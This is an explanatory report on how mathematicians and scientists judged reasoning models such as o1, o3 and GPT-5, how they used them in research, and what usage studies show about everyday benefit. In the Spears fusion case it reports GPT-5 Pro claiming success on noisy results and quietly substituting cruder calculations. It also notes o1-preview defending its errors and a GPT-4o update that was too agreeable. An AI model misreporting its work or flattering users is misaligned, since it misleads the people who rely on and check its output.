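The closest thing to a survey from this period is Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025), in which fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini-high's full working on 29 FrontierMath attempts. The model had reached the right answer in 13 of them.

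The reviewers all found the model extremely knowledgeable. In about two thirds of the attempts, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results, which it could often do even when the problem's author had deliberately hidden the technique needed. But about three quarters of the attempts contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms and formulas. One reviewer described the model trying to open web pages that did not exist. Another saw it guess a correct general rule and use it without trying to prove it. A third complained that it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after trying them all.

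Fourteen reviewers are too few to represent the whole profession, and OpenAI ran the tests and supplied the working they reviewed. There seems to have been no wider poll of mathematicians in these years. Still, the reviewers' description closely matches what others said about different models.

Mathematicians most consistently praise the models' knowledge of the literature. A Berkeley attendee cited in the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* was most impressed by o4-mini's searches, which found obscure but critical papers. Asok says the models routinely produced useful lists of references. OpenAI reports that before Ryu tried research problems, he used ChatGPT while writing lectures, asking it to prove results he knew were true but whose proofs he could not recall.

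The models also did fairly well on routine lemmas. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on Aaronson's post, described a lemma listing all whole numbers a and b for which b divides a² + a + 1 and a divides b + 1 (2 and 7, for example). He wanted a version for Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers. He worked it out himself and then gave the problem to GPT-5, which got essentially the right result with some guidance and a few minor errors. He could not say whether asking the model first would have been faster.

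The 2025 accounts contain less about counterexamples, though Asok found the models' code useful for producing examples. In October 2025 Tao had ChatGPT calculate some numerical values and write the Python code for them, which saved him several hours, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto posted a thread about his experiments with o3 and o4-mini. *AI for Mathematics* (Gadgil, 2025) quotes his conclusion that these models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were "genuinely useful for some math research tasks".

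Sam Hopkins had a worse experience, telling Aaronson that his exchanges also ran to several rounds but usually ended with arguments whose hidden errors took a long time to find. He called this "a way to burn precious research time unproductively". Using a second chatbot as a reviewer had not helped much.

The difference probably depends largely on how easily mathematicians can check the output. They can look up a reference in a minute and test a program by running it. Aaronson could verify his sum easily. A long proof with one bad line may take longer to check than to write, and in that case a model that is wrong four times out of five can waste more time than it saves.

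### How far to trust these reports

Few of these mathematicians were chosen at random. Epoch paid the Berkeley attendees $1,500 each and covered their travel, and Ono was already working for Epoch as a freelance consultant. Google commissioned the Epoch report in which two professional mathematicians called Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a generally helpful research assistant. Greta Panova, who helped Asok with his sceptical post, was also one of two mathematicians Epoch contracted for its *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. Tao had been working with mathematicians at Google DeepMind since January 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

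Mathematicians did not always have a financial incentive to praise the models. Epoch offered $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that o4-mini could not solve, so the problem writers stood to gain when the model failed. Jang and Ryu acknowledge funding from the US Air Force and Samsung, but none from an AI company.

A bigger problem is that nobody counted the failures. Ryu picked a question that he thought might have a short proof, and he says he would have given up after three days without GPT-5. If another mathematician had spent three days with GPT-5 and got nowhere, they would have had no paper to write, and OpenAI would have had no reason to contact them. People also announce successes before anyone has checked them. While peer review was still pending, Johannes Schmitt announced on X that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves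 open math problem without human help*.

One experiment in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) was better designed in this respect. A researcher gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper on optimisation and asked it to improve the main result, knowing that a second version already contained a better one. GPT-5's result was about halfway between the two. This was only one trial, but the researcher says it was his first attempt and that he tried no other papers, so he did not select it from among failures.

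The most believable parts of these accounts are the embarrassing admissions. Aaronson gained nothing by admitting that he had missed a standard trick, and Jang and Ryu could have withdrawn their false result without saying that they had failed to check it. The accounts are good evidence that GPT-5 could sometimes give an expert a useful idea, but not of how often it did.

### Later views

Several of the same people spoke differently about the models in 2026. At a conference in March, Tao said that current models were "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao*. OpenAI was describing its own product, but by then Tao was regularly using ChatGPT for code and images in his research. Aaronson, who had joked in September 2025 that he was grateful for tenure, titled a May 2026 post *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

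Litt's view changed more slowly. In July 2025 he warned against reading too much into recent progress, because good research takes months or years and models still had trouble with long-term planning and consistency (quoted in Willison 2025). In January 2026 he put current models at "about the level of a contest problem". In the weeks after January he gave a more mixed verdict, telling Scientific American that it was "absolutely very impressive" that models could sometimes solve the research problems in a challenge called First Proof, but that they were also "generating a huge amount of garbage". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says Litt's January judgement was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős.

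Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had predicted in 2000 that computers would take over the boring parts of mathematics, but that this golden age would be short because they would then become good at proving theorems. In 2026, he wrote that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. Aaronson, by comparison, had needed eight prompts to get one step of a proof, and had to explain to the model why it was wrong. The Decoder quotes Gowers as finding the experience "very strange and not particularly pleasant", though he was glad to have the solutions. He was more worried that people would stop spending years becoming experts, and that the literature would keep growing with nobody left who understood it.

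## What did scientists who used the models report?

Theoretical physicists reported much the same things as the mathematicians, since much of their work is mathematics. Reports from laboratory scientists are harder to judge, because a biologist can't tell whether a model's explanation is right just by reading it carefully, and the experiment that would settle it may take weeks.

### First impressions of o1

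On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory were meeting colleagues at the University of Michigan. Almost twenty of them dropped their agenda and spent the next few days trying the model on their own research. *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* (Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the results on 16 problems. The researchers rated the solution acceptable or better in 80 percent of the projects and strong or better in 40 percent. Most thought the model was about as good an assistant as a master's or PhD student.

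The clearest success was a calculation about random directions in many dimensions, which one researcher needed to complete a proof. o1-preview solved it on the first attempt, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed even with hints. A researcher in quantum algorithms reduced a day of tedious algebra to about an hour, including checking it.

Other projects went badly. One researcher asked o1-preview for results from their own unpublished thesis work in control theory, and it made critical errors about stability and then defended them. Another found it slower and wordier than its predecessor at forecasting turbulence. Its suggestions for a tougher alloy were sensible but not new, and debugging its scripts took much of the time the scripts saved.

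The quantum researcher concluded that the gains depended heavily on being able to check the output quickly. Nobody could do that in the one biology project, which was to design a protein that changes its function with its surroundings, because a few days is too short to make a protein and see whether it works. The write-up still favours o1-preview over GPT-4o, partly because o1-preview listed nine types of sensor instead of four and filled 50 table rows instead of 20. A longer list may help with brainstorming, but it doesn't show that the design works.

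All but one of the researchers said access to the tool was essential or important. However, they were asked to include the improvements they expected over the next few years, so they were partly rating models that did not exist yet. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not rigorous.

In a more famous case that autumn, Kyle Kabasares, a NASA physicist, asked o1 to recreate the code from his doctoral thesis. According to a translated blog post on Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology site, o1 did it in an hour and six prompts, while he had needed ten months. But o1's code ran on artificial data that he had asked o1 to create, while his own had to handle real observations. Kabasares also already knew exactly what the finished program should do, and a doctoral student spends much of those ten months working that out.

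### Physicists and GPT-5

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection from November 2025, has 14 authors, seven of whom list OpenAI as an employer. Four of its cases come from the natural sciences, and of the four scientists in those cases, only the physicist Alex Lupsasca was at OpenAI.

Lupsasca was sceptical at first. In early 2025 he had used only the free version of ChatGPT, and considered it useful mainly for proofreading grant proposals. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that a friend with a better subscription then suggested giving the model an equation he had been unable to solve, for magnetic fields around pulsars. The model solved it in 11 minutes, using a formula from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo.

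He later tested GPT-5 Pro on a result of his own that it had not seen. He asked it to find the symmetries (the transformations that turn one solution into another) of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes the model answered that there were none worth mentioning. Lupsasca started a new session and first asked about the same equation without the black hole, which the model solved in ten minutes. He then repeated the original question, and after 18 minutes it gave the correct symmetries. OpenAI describes this as "minimal guidance", and it was short, but Lupsasca gave it knowing that the first answer was wrong.

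Robert Scherrer of Vanderbilt University had a problem about cosmic strings, thin defects that may have formed in the early universe. A loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a basic frequency and its multiples. Earlier work had argued that the power Pₙ at the nth multiple falls as 1/n², but Scherrer's numerical results disagreed. After about six months, he had derived a formula for square loops when n is even:

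Pₙ ∝ (γ + ln π + ln n) / n²

Here γ is a constant, about 0.577. The numerator roughly doubles between n = 10 and n = 1,000, so the power falls more slowly than the earlier work implied. GPT-5 Pro used a different method to find that the same formula holds for large odd n, which took it 40 minutes. It also supplied a correction of about 4 percent at n = 1 and less than half a percent at n = 3. An earlier attempt had run for hours without an answer before Scherrer stopped it and added a reference to his previous paper. He knew from his numerical work roughly what the answer should be, and the model checked its formula against direct numerical calculations, so a serious mistake would have been easy to see.

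Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a simplified simulation of burning fusion fuel with GPT-5 Pro. He estimates that six hours of his time replaced six person-months of work, which he calls a factor of about 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, six months is 960 hours, so the factor is 160, which is still large if his six-month estimate is right.

Spears warns that the model reported success when the results were only noise, and replaced detailed calculations with cruder ones without saying so. He seems to have missed at least one such replacement. He writes that the simulation spreads part of the fusion heat over a distance, and his theory of the results relies on this heat arriving ahead of the burning region. But the code printed with the case releases the heat where it is produced, and never calls the function that computes the distance. Spears took the agreement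 between simulation and theory as evidence that the model had not misled him. If he ran the printed code, that agreement is weaker evidence than he thought.

### One experiment with immune cells

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, gave GPT-5 Pro the results of an experiment his group had done several years earlier and never fully explained. The group had activated human immune cells called T cells in the presence of 2-DG, a glucose-like molecule that interferes with the cells' use of sugar. They removed the 2-DG after two days and let the cells multiply. Two weeks later, the cultures contained far more Th17 cells, a type that promotes inflammation.

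Unutmaz uploaded an unpublished figure with a description of the experiment and asked for explanations and follow-up experiments. After 17 minutes, the model answered that giving the cells less glucose had a weaker effect than 2-DG, so lack of energy could not be the whole explanation. 2-DG also disrupts the sugar chains that cells attach to many of their proteins. One of these proteins is the receptor for IL-2, a signal that normally holds back Th17 cells. If the receptor is damaged, the signal weakens and more Th17 cells develop. Unutmaz had not thought of this link to IL-2, and he found it convincing.

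The model then proposed adding mannose, a sugar that restores the chains without restoring the cells' use of glucose. If mannose removed the effect, the missing chains were the likely cause. Unutmaz's group had already done this experiment, weeks after the original one, and mannose had removed the effect. They had also described the experiment in a preprint, and he acknowledges that GPT-5 Pro may have had information about it.

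| GPT-5 Pro's proposal | What the laboratory already had |
|---|---|
| Mannose should reverse the effect | A matching result, in a preprint |
| A weaker IL-2 signal explains the extra Th17 cells | No test of this explanation |
| 2-DG weakens the signal that activates T cells | A matching result, unpublished |
| T cells engineered to attack lymphoma should kill more of it after 2-DG treatment | A matching result, unpublished |

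The lymphoma prediction is the best evidence in the case because the model could not have read the result. But the model mainly predicted that killing would go up rather than down, after a long exchange about how 2-DG might improve such cells. Unutmaz also knew the answer when he chose the question. Nobody had tested the idea he valued most, the role of IL-2.

He claims more than this in his summary. He writes that the model's proposed next steps "held up in the lab", although the laboratory had done the confirming experiments before he asked. He also credits the model with predicting that only memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before, would show the effect, but in the reply he prints, the model draws this conclusion from his own data on the two kinds of cell.

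Unutmaz thought GPT-5 Pro had done enough to deserve co-authorship. In the same collection, the mathematician Timothy Gowers applies a stricter rule, which he uses for his own students. A supervisor earns co-authorship by struggling with the problem and finding something less obvious, but not by offering a helpful idea that comes naturally from standard expertise. Gowers thought the models had given him only the standard kind of help. Unutmaz's case may well be similar, since the effect of 2-DG on sugar chains was already known and the model's contribution was to connect it with his figure. That help is still valuable, particularly in a field with more papers than anyone can read.

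A fairer test would record the model's predictions before anyone did the experiments and count its failures too, but it would be slow. Aaronson could check the sum that GPT-5 suggested by working through the algebra, while repeating Unutmaz's experiment once takes more than two weeks. The model had listed several mechanisms that fitted his figure, and only new measurements could distinguish between them. The same delay affects training, since no laboratory could provide feedback as fast as DeepSeek's automatic checks.

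### Exam scores and laboratory work

Unlike a GPQA question, a research problem comes with no list of options, and the data needed to solve it may not exist yet. The scores by subject do seem to match scientists' experience, since o1 did best in physics and the most convincing reports of useful help come from theoretical physics. But the Los Alamos projects on turbulence and control theory were also close to physics, and the same model that solved the problem about random directions was little help with them.

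ProtocolQA is a written test that comes closer to laboratory work by asking about written laboratory procedures. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported in 2024 that o1-preview scored 81 percent on it. In October 2025, Anthropic claimed that Claude scored 83 percent, compared with 79 percent for people, according to Buntz (2025) in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*. If the two companies used the same version of the test, models were already about as good as people at these questions in the autumn of 2024.

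Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such ability helps people do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks without instructions or human help. The researchers' preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

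Four people with the models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group, which did not have them (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could have missed a large benefit. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a significant difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model group's success rate relative to the internet group's runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times.

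Other measures looked better for the models. The group with access to them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant when the researchers counted every participant. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues planned an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that the group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none.

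The chat records help to explain why the effect was not larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but for another they often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with the models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

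Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their scores on biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that such scores exaggerate what a novice can do with a model. It is not evidence of how much a model helps an expert such as Unutmaz, who already had the equipment, the data and the judgement to ignore a bad suggestion. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### Reports from 2026

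In January 2026, OpenAI said in *AI as a scientific collaborator* that about 1.3 million people a week were using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. The figure includes students as well as researchers, and it counts everyone who asked, whether or not they got anything useful.

Much of the reported help was still with code and calculation. Astrophysicist Chi-kwan Chan used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to write and test methods for simulating black holes. The University of Arizona (2026) says this produced candidate algorithms that could make the simulations much faster. Chan says in OpenAI's *Creating new simulations of black holes with Codex* that Codex lets his team concentrate on the science instead of the coding. Models are well suited to this work because a computer can immediately run a simulation method and compare its output with known cases.

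Anthropic made a larger claim on 23 September 2026, when it announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to find interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 copies of the model searched for 21 hours, selected 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One copy identified a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

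Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published the finding, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biologists could not access them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

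Mestre could be right about who found the pattern first even if he is wrong about how Claude found it. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and claims only to have discovered the repeating DNA beside it. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the search was independent, because Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts and only it can inspect Claude's training data.

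Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company suspected the system could be a new way of editing genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic's researchers had not yet determined what the system does.

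## Did better mathematics change the answers most people asked for?

In January 2025, Time magazine published an explanation of why specialists and ordinary users disagreed about AI. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) argued that AI was still progressing, but that most people could not see it because the models were improving at tasks those people never gave them.

His main examples came from science and programming. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest GPQA questions, and fifteen months later o1 beat the experts. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, rose from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent in a year. He wrote that most people would miss the improvement in science because they do not do graduate-level science. He worried that politicians would ignore progress they could not see for themselves.

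In June 2024, Lovely had written that models had improved only marginally since GPT-4. In *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), his newsletter post about the essay, he says he now thinks he was wrong. But one of his examples of invisible progress, the 72 percent result, was invisible simply because it came from o3, which OpenAI had announced less than three weeks earlier and had not released.

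Another piece of Lovely's evidence has since been discredited, though his argument about invisibility did not depend on it. The essay originally cited a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, which claimed that materials scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials. MIT said in a statement on 16 May, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and had asked for its withdrawal. Lovely added a correction to his newsletter the next day, and Time later removed the passage. The Time essay still says there is some evidence that AI is speeding up research, but no longer cites a study for this.

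It does depend on what people ask chatbots, and Lovely gave no figures for that.

### What people asked ChatGPT

Some eight months later, OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A small version of GPT-5 sorted the messages into 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. No researcher read the messages, but they checked the sorting method against human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an employer.

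These are the five largest identifiable topics, as shares of all messages:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, health, ideas) | about 29% | about 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

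Over the whole period, programming made up 4.2 percent of messages and mathematical calculation 3 percent. Technical help lost share partly because other uses grew faster. Requests for it still roughly doubled, since total messages rose more than fivefold.

The study probably undercounts mathematics and programming. It leaves out business and university accounts, and users who gave their age as under 18, who may well ask for a lot of homework help. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that much programming had moved to specialised tools outside ChatGPT. The study also counts a request to explain derivatives and integrals as tutoring rather than mathematics.

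The sample requests for mathematical calculation are very easy, such as dividing 400,000 by 23, finding the square root of 144 and converting 150 kilometres to miles. GPT-4o could probably do all of them, so a model with a better AIME score would not have helped the people who asked.

A rough calculation shows how rarely the AIME gains would have mattered. Suppose that 3 percent of messages are mathematical, that one in a hundred of those is as hard as an AIME problem, and that everyone switches from GPT-4o, which solved 12 percent of such problems, to o1, which solved 74 percent. The share of all messages that goes from a wrong answer to a right one is then:

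0.03 × 0.01 × (0.74 − 0.12) = 0.000186

That is about one message in 5,400. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, an average user would see one such improvement about every four years.

The figure of one in a hundred is only an assumption. If one mathematical message in ten were that hard, one message in 540 would get a better answer, or one every five months for the average user. Even if all mathematical messages were that hard, only one message in 54 would. The calculation also leaves out gains on easier problems. On MATH, a collection of contest questions mostly easier than the AIME, OpenAI reported scores of 60.3 percent for GPT-4o and 94.8 percent for o1. If a tenth of mathematical messages were at that level, about one message in 970 would get a better answer.

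But the average user is a poor guide to the effect of better mathematics, because relatively few people ask hard mathematical questions. Even one message in 5,400 amounted to almost half a million messages a day in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that technical help made up 37 percent of work messages from people in computing jobs, 16 percent from engineers and scientists, and about 8 percent from everyone else, so someone in computing had many more chances to notice a better model than someone in sales.

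### Which answers people preferred

Better reasoning might also have improved answers to questions unrelated to mathematics. When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it had people who helped train its models compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some natural-language tasks.

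This test probably made o1-preview look better than it would on most people's requests, which are easier than the challenging ones OpenAI chose. In the usage study, writing made up about 40 percent of work messages, and about two thirds of all writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, such as shortening a paragraph.

Answers to knowledge questions improved too, but not by much. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, but its overall score was 90.8 percent against GPT-4o's 88.0 percent. That is about three more right answers per hundred questions. Few people would notice the difference in ordinary use, particularly if they were asking because they did not know the answer.

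### Does practice in mathematics help with anything else?

If training on mathematics also made a model better at giving advice or following instructions, far more people would benefit. Researchers have mostly tested this on small open models, because they can control exactly what those models are trained on.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, and another learned by reinforcement learning on the final answers. The table gives their scores in percent.

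| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

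Imitation taught the model nearly as much contest mathematics as reinforcement learning did, but badly damaged its ability to follow instructions. In one example, the task was to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The researchers compared each trained model's choice of words with what the original model would have ranked highest. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, while imitation had changed 158, many of them words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" that suit a mathematics solution but not a resignation email.

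Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well. Their table supports this for science and programming, but elsewhere it mostly shows that the training did no harm. Scores rose by 43 points on AIME, 2.6 on medical questions and 0.8 on instruction-following.

Their summary measure, the transferability index, makes the transfer look larger. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. For everyday tasks that need little reasoning, the index for reinforcement learning was 29 percent. But nearly nine tenths of the gain on these tasks comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 counts as an improvement of 182 percent. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5 percent. A starting score as low as 10 percent suggests that, before reinforcement learning, the model often failed to give its answers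 in the expected form, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open models with the versions developers had trained them from. On average, the models had gained 2.9 points on the kinds of task they had practised and lost 3.2 points on other kinds. They also trained three copies of a very small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, programming, or subjects such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics improved results in programming, and vice versa, but the gains did not carry over to legal, financial and medical questions. The small model had already learned from R1's solutions, so it may have had less to gain from more practice.

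Skills seem to transfer to mathematics more easily than from mathematics to other subjects. Hu and colleagues' third copy improved at mathematics and programming even though it had practised neither. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that another small model gained about 20 points on MATH500 whichever of four kinds of problem it practised, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly when it practised those. These exercises may partly teach a model to work carefully and finish with a clear answer, which is very useful on a mathematics test.

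The effect of mathematics training on other tasks also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3. Both got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning makes a model favour the strategies that worked during training, which helps on a new task only if those strategies suit it. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 different strategies per question after training, compared with 3.2 before.

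Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation. Qwen started as a pretrained model with no chat training, so it had much more room to improve at answering in the right form than Gemma, which was already a finished chat model. Gemma's results are therefore closer to what a ChatGPT user would notice when moving from a chat model to a reasoning model.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) falls between the optimists and the pessimists. It found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but improved them only a little. None of these experiments used a model nearly as capable as o3 or GPT-5, and companies do not train their products on mathematics alone. R1's scores on ordinary requests rose most when DeepSeek trained it on preferences. Everyday answers could therefore improve a great deal for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

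### Signs that everyday answers improved

The AIME calculation leaves out most of what a reasoning model might do for an ordinary user. In the usage study, tutoring made up 10.2 percent of messages. Tutoring, programming and mathematical calculation together made up about one message in six, or four or five a week for the average user. Many of those requests would gain little from a reasoning model, since explaining the causes of the French Revolution, for example, does not take a long calculation. But a student working through algebra or physics benefits when the tutor makes fewer mistakes, even if the problems are all easier than the AIME's.

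Answers improved most clearly in programming. OpenAI's reviewers preferred o1-preview's code, software-repair scores rose steeply, and in Huan and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics alone also improved programming. Non-specialists who wrote small programs or spreadsheets for themselves could have noticed the difference.

The transfer experiments give little reason to think that better mathematics improved answers to health questions. Many of these questions are also simple. Whether ice reduces pimples, one of the study's examples, only requires recalling a fact. Longer reasoning would more plausibly help someone who has several symptoms and takes several medicines, because the answer depends on how they interact.

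ChatGPT's answers to factual questions could improve for a different reason, since it could search the web. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent while total use grew more than fivefold, so people sent at least eight times as many such messages. They probably wouldn't have done so if the answers had been getting worse, though many were new users who had never seen the older answers.

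Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure satisfaction by having GPT-5 classify whether a user's next message sounded pleased or displeased. Among exchanges with a clear verdict, good ones outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one by July 2025.

A shift in what people asked could explain some of that change. Technical help, which got relatively poor ratings, shrank as a share of use, while casual conversation, which got the best ratings, grew. Image requests had the opposite effect, because they got the worst ratings and grew quickly. A friendlier chatbot could also get more pleased replies without being more accurate. But the researchers found that users who had joined at the same time sent more messages on average as the months passed, which they attribute partly to better models and partly to users finding new uses for them.

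These figures count against the strongest version of Lovely's argument, that ordinary users had nothing to notice. They count at least as much against the claim that the everyday chatbot had stopped improving, because satisfaction was rising in the months before GPT-5 came out.

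## Which models did most users have in front of them?

The rise in satisfaction before GPT-5 probably owed little to reasoning models, because few people were using them. On a given day, fewer than one in a hundred of ChatGPT's free users did. Most were using GPT-4o or a smaller model that took over when they reached a limit. GPT-4o itself kept changing, though. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* list updates in March and April 2025 that were meant to make it clearer and better at technical problems. (OpenAI withdrew the latest one at the end of April because it had made the model too agreeable.)

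### Who could use what

Most of the dates and limits below come from OpenAI's release notes and announcements. Plus is ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription, Team is a plan for small businesses, and Go is a plan that costs about $5 a month.

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Plus and Team | 30 messages a week, raised to 50 after five days |
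| December 2024 | o1 pro mode | Pro, a new plan at $200 a month | Pro also included unlimited use of o1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Anyone, free | |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Everyone, through a "Reason" button on the free plan | 150 messages a day for Plus and Team; not stated for free users |
| April 2025 | o3 | Paying subscribers | 50 messages a week for Plus and Team |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Everyone | 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking for Plus; much lower overall limits for free users |
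| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Everyone | Free and Go users had to select Thinking themselves |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Free and Go, as the default | Unlimited text chats, with a "Think" button for harder questions |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations at first | |

The cap on o1-preview allowed about four messages a day at first and about seven after OpenAI raised it. The model also couldn't search the web or accept files and images, and OpenAI (2024) told customers that GPT-4o would be more capable for many common cases in the near term. A subscriber who took that advice would have used o1-preview only for the occasional hard problem.

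o3-mini was the first reasoning model that free ChatGPT users could try. It was not the first free one anywhere, since DeepSeek's R1 was already out. Microsoft had also made o1 free in its Copilot assistant a few days earlier, according to Tech Edition (2025). OpenAI did not say how often free users could press the Reason button. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* (2025) guessed at a handful of questions an hour.

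A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Limitations on the OpenAI o-series reasoning models on ChatGPT*, lists the cap on o3 and a limit of 150 messages a day with the smaller o4-mini for the same subscribers. Four months later, Plus subscribers could send 60 times as many messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking as they previously could to o3.

The strongest models still required a paid plan. Ryu, Scherrer and Unutmaz did the work described earlier with GPT-5 Pro, which at launch was available only on the $200 plan and the Team plan. Lupsasca's early scepticism came from using the free version of ChatGPT. Free users who read about these results and then tried ChatGPT were using a different model.

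Even GPT-5's published scores were not a fair guide to what most people would get, because OpenAI measured them with reasoning effort set to high. OpenAI described that setting as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

### How the router chose a model

Before GPT-5, people picked a model from a menu. A subscriber who reached the cap on o3 saw a pop-up and could no longer select it. GPT-5 replaced most of this with the model router, which OpenAI described in its launch announcement. It worked roughly as follows:

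1. When a user sent a message, the router assessed the type of conversation, how complex the request was, whether it needed tools such as web search, and whether the user had asked for more thought, for example by writing "think hard about this".
2. It sent most messages to a fast model and harder ones to GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model. Paying users could skip this step by choosing GPT-5 Thinking themselves.
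3. If the user had reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of the chosen model answered instead.
4. OpenAI kept training the router on what happened next: when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and how often answers were correct.

OpenAI did not publish how it weighted these signals, which matters because they can conflict. If most people prefer a quick reply to a slightly better one, a router trained on their preferences will send fewer questions to the reasoning model.

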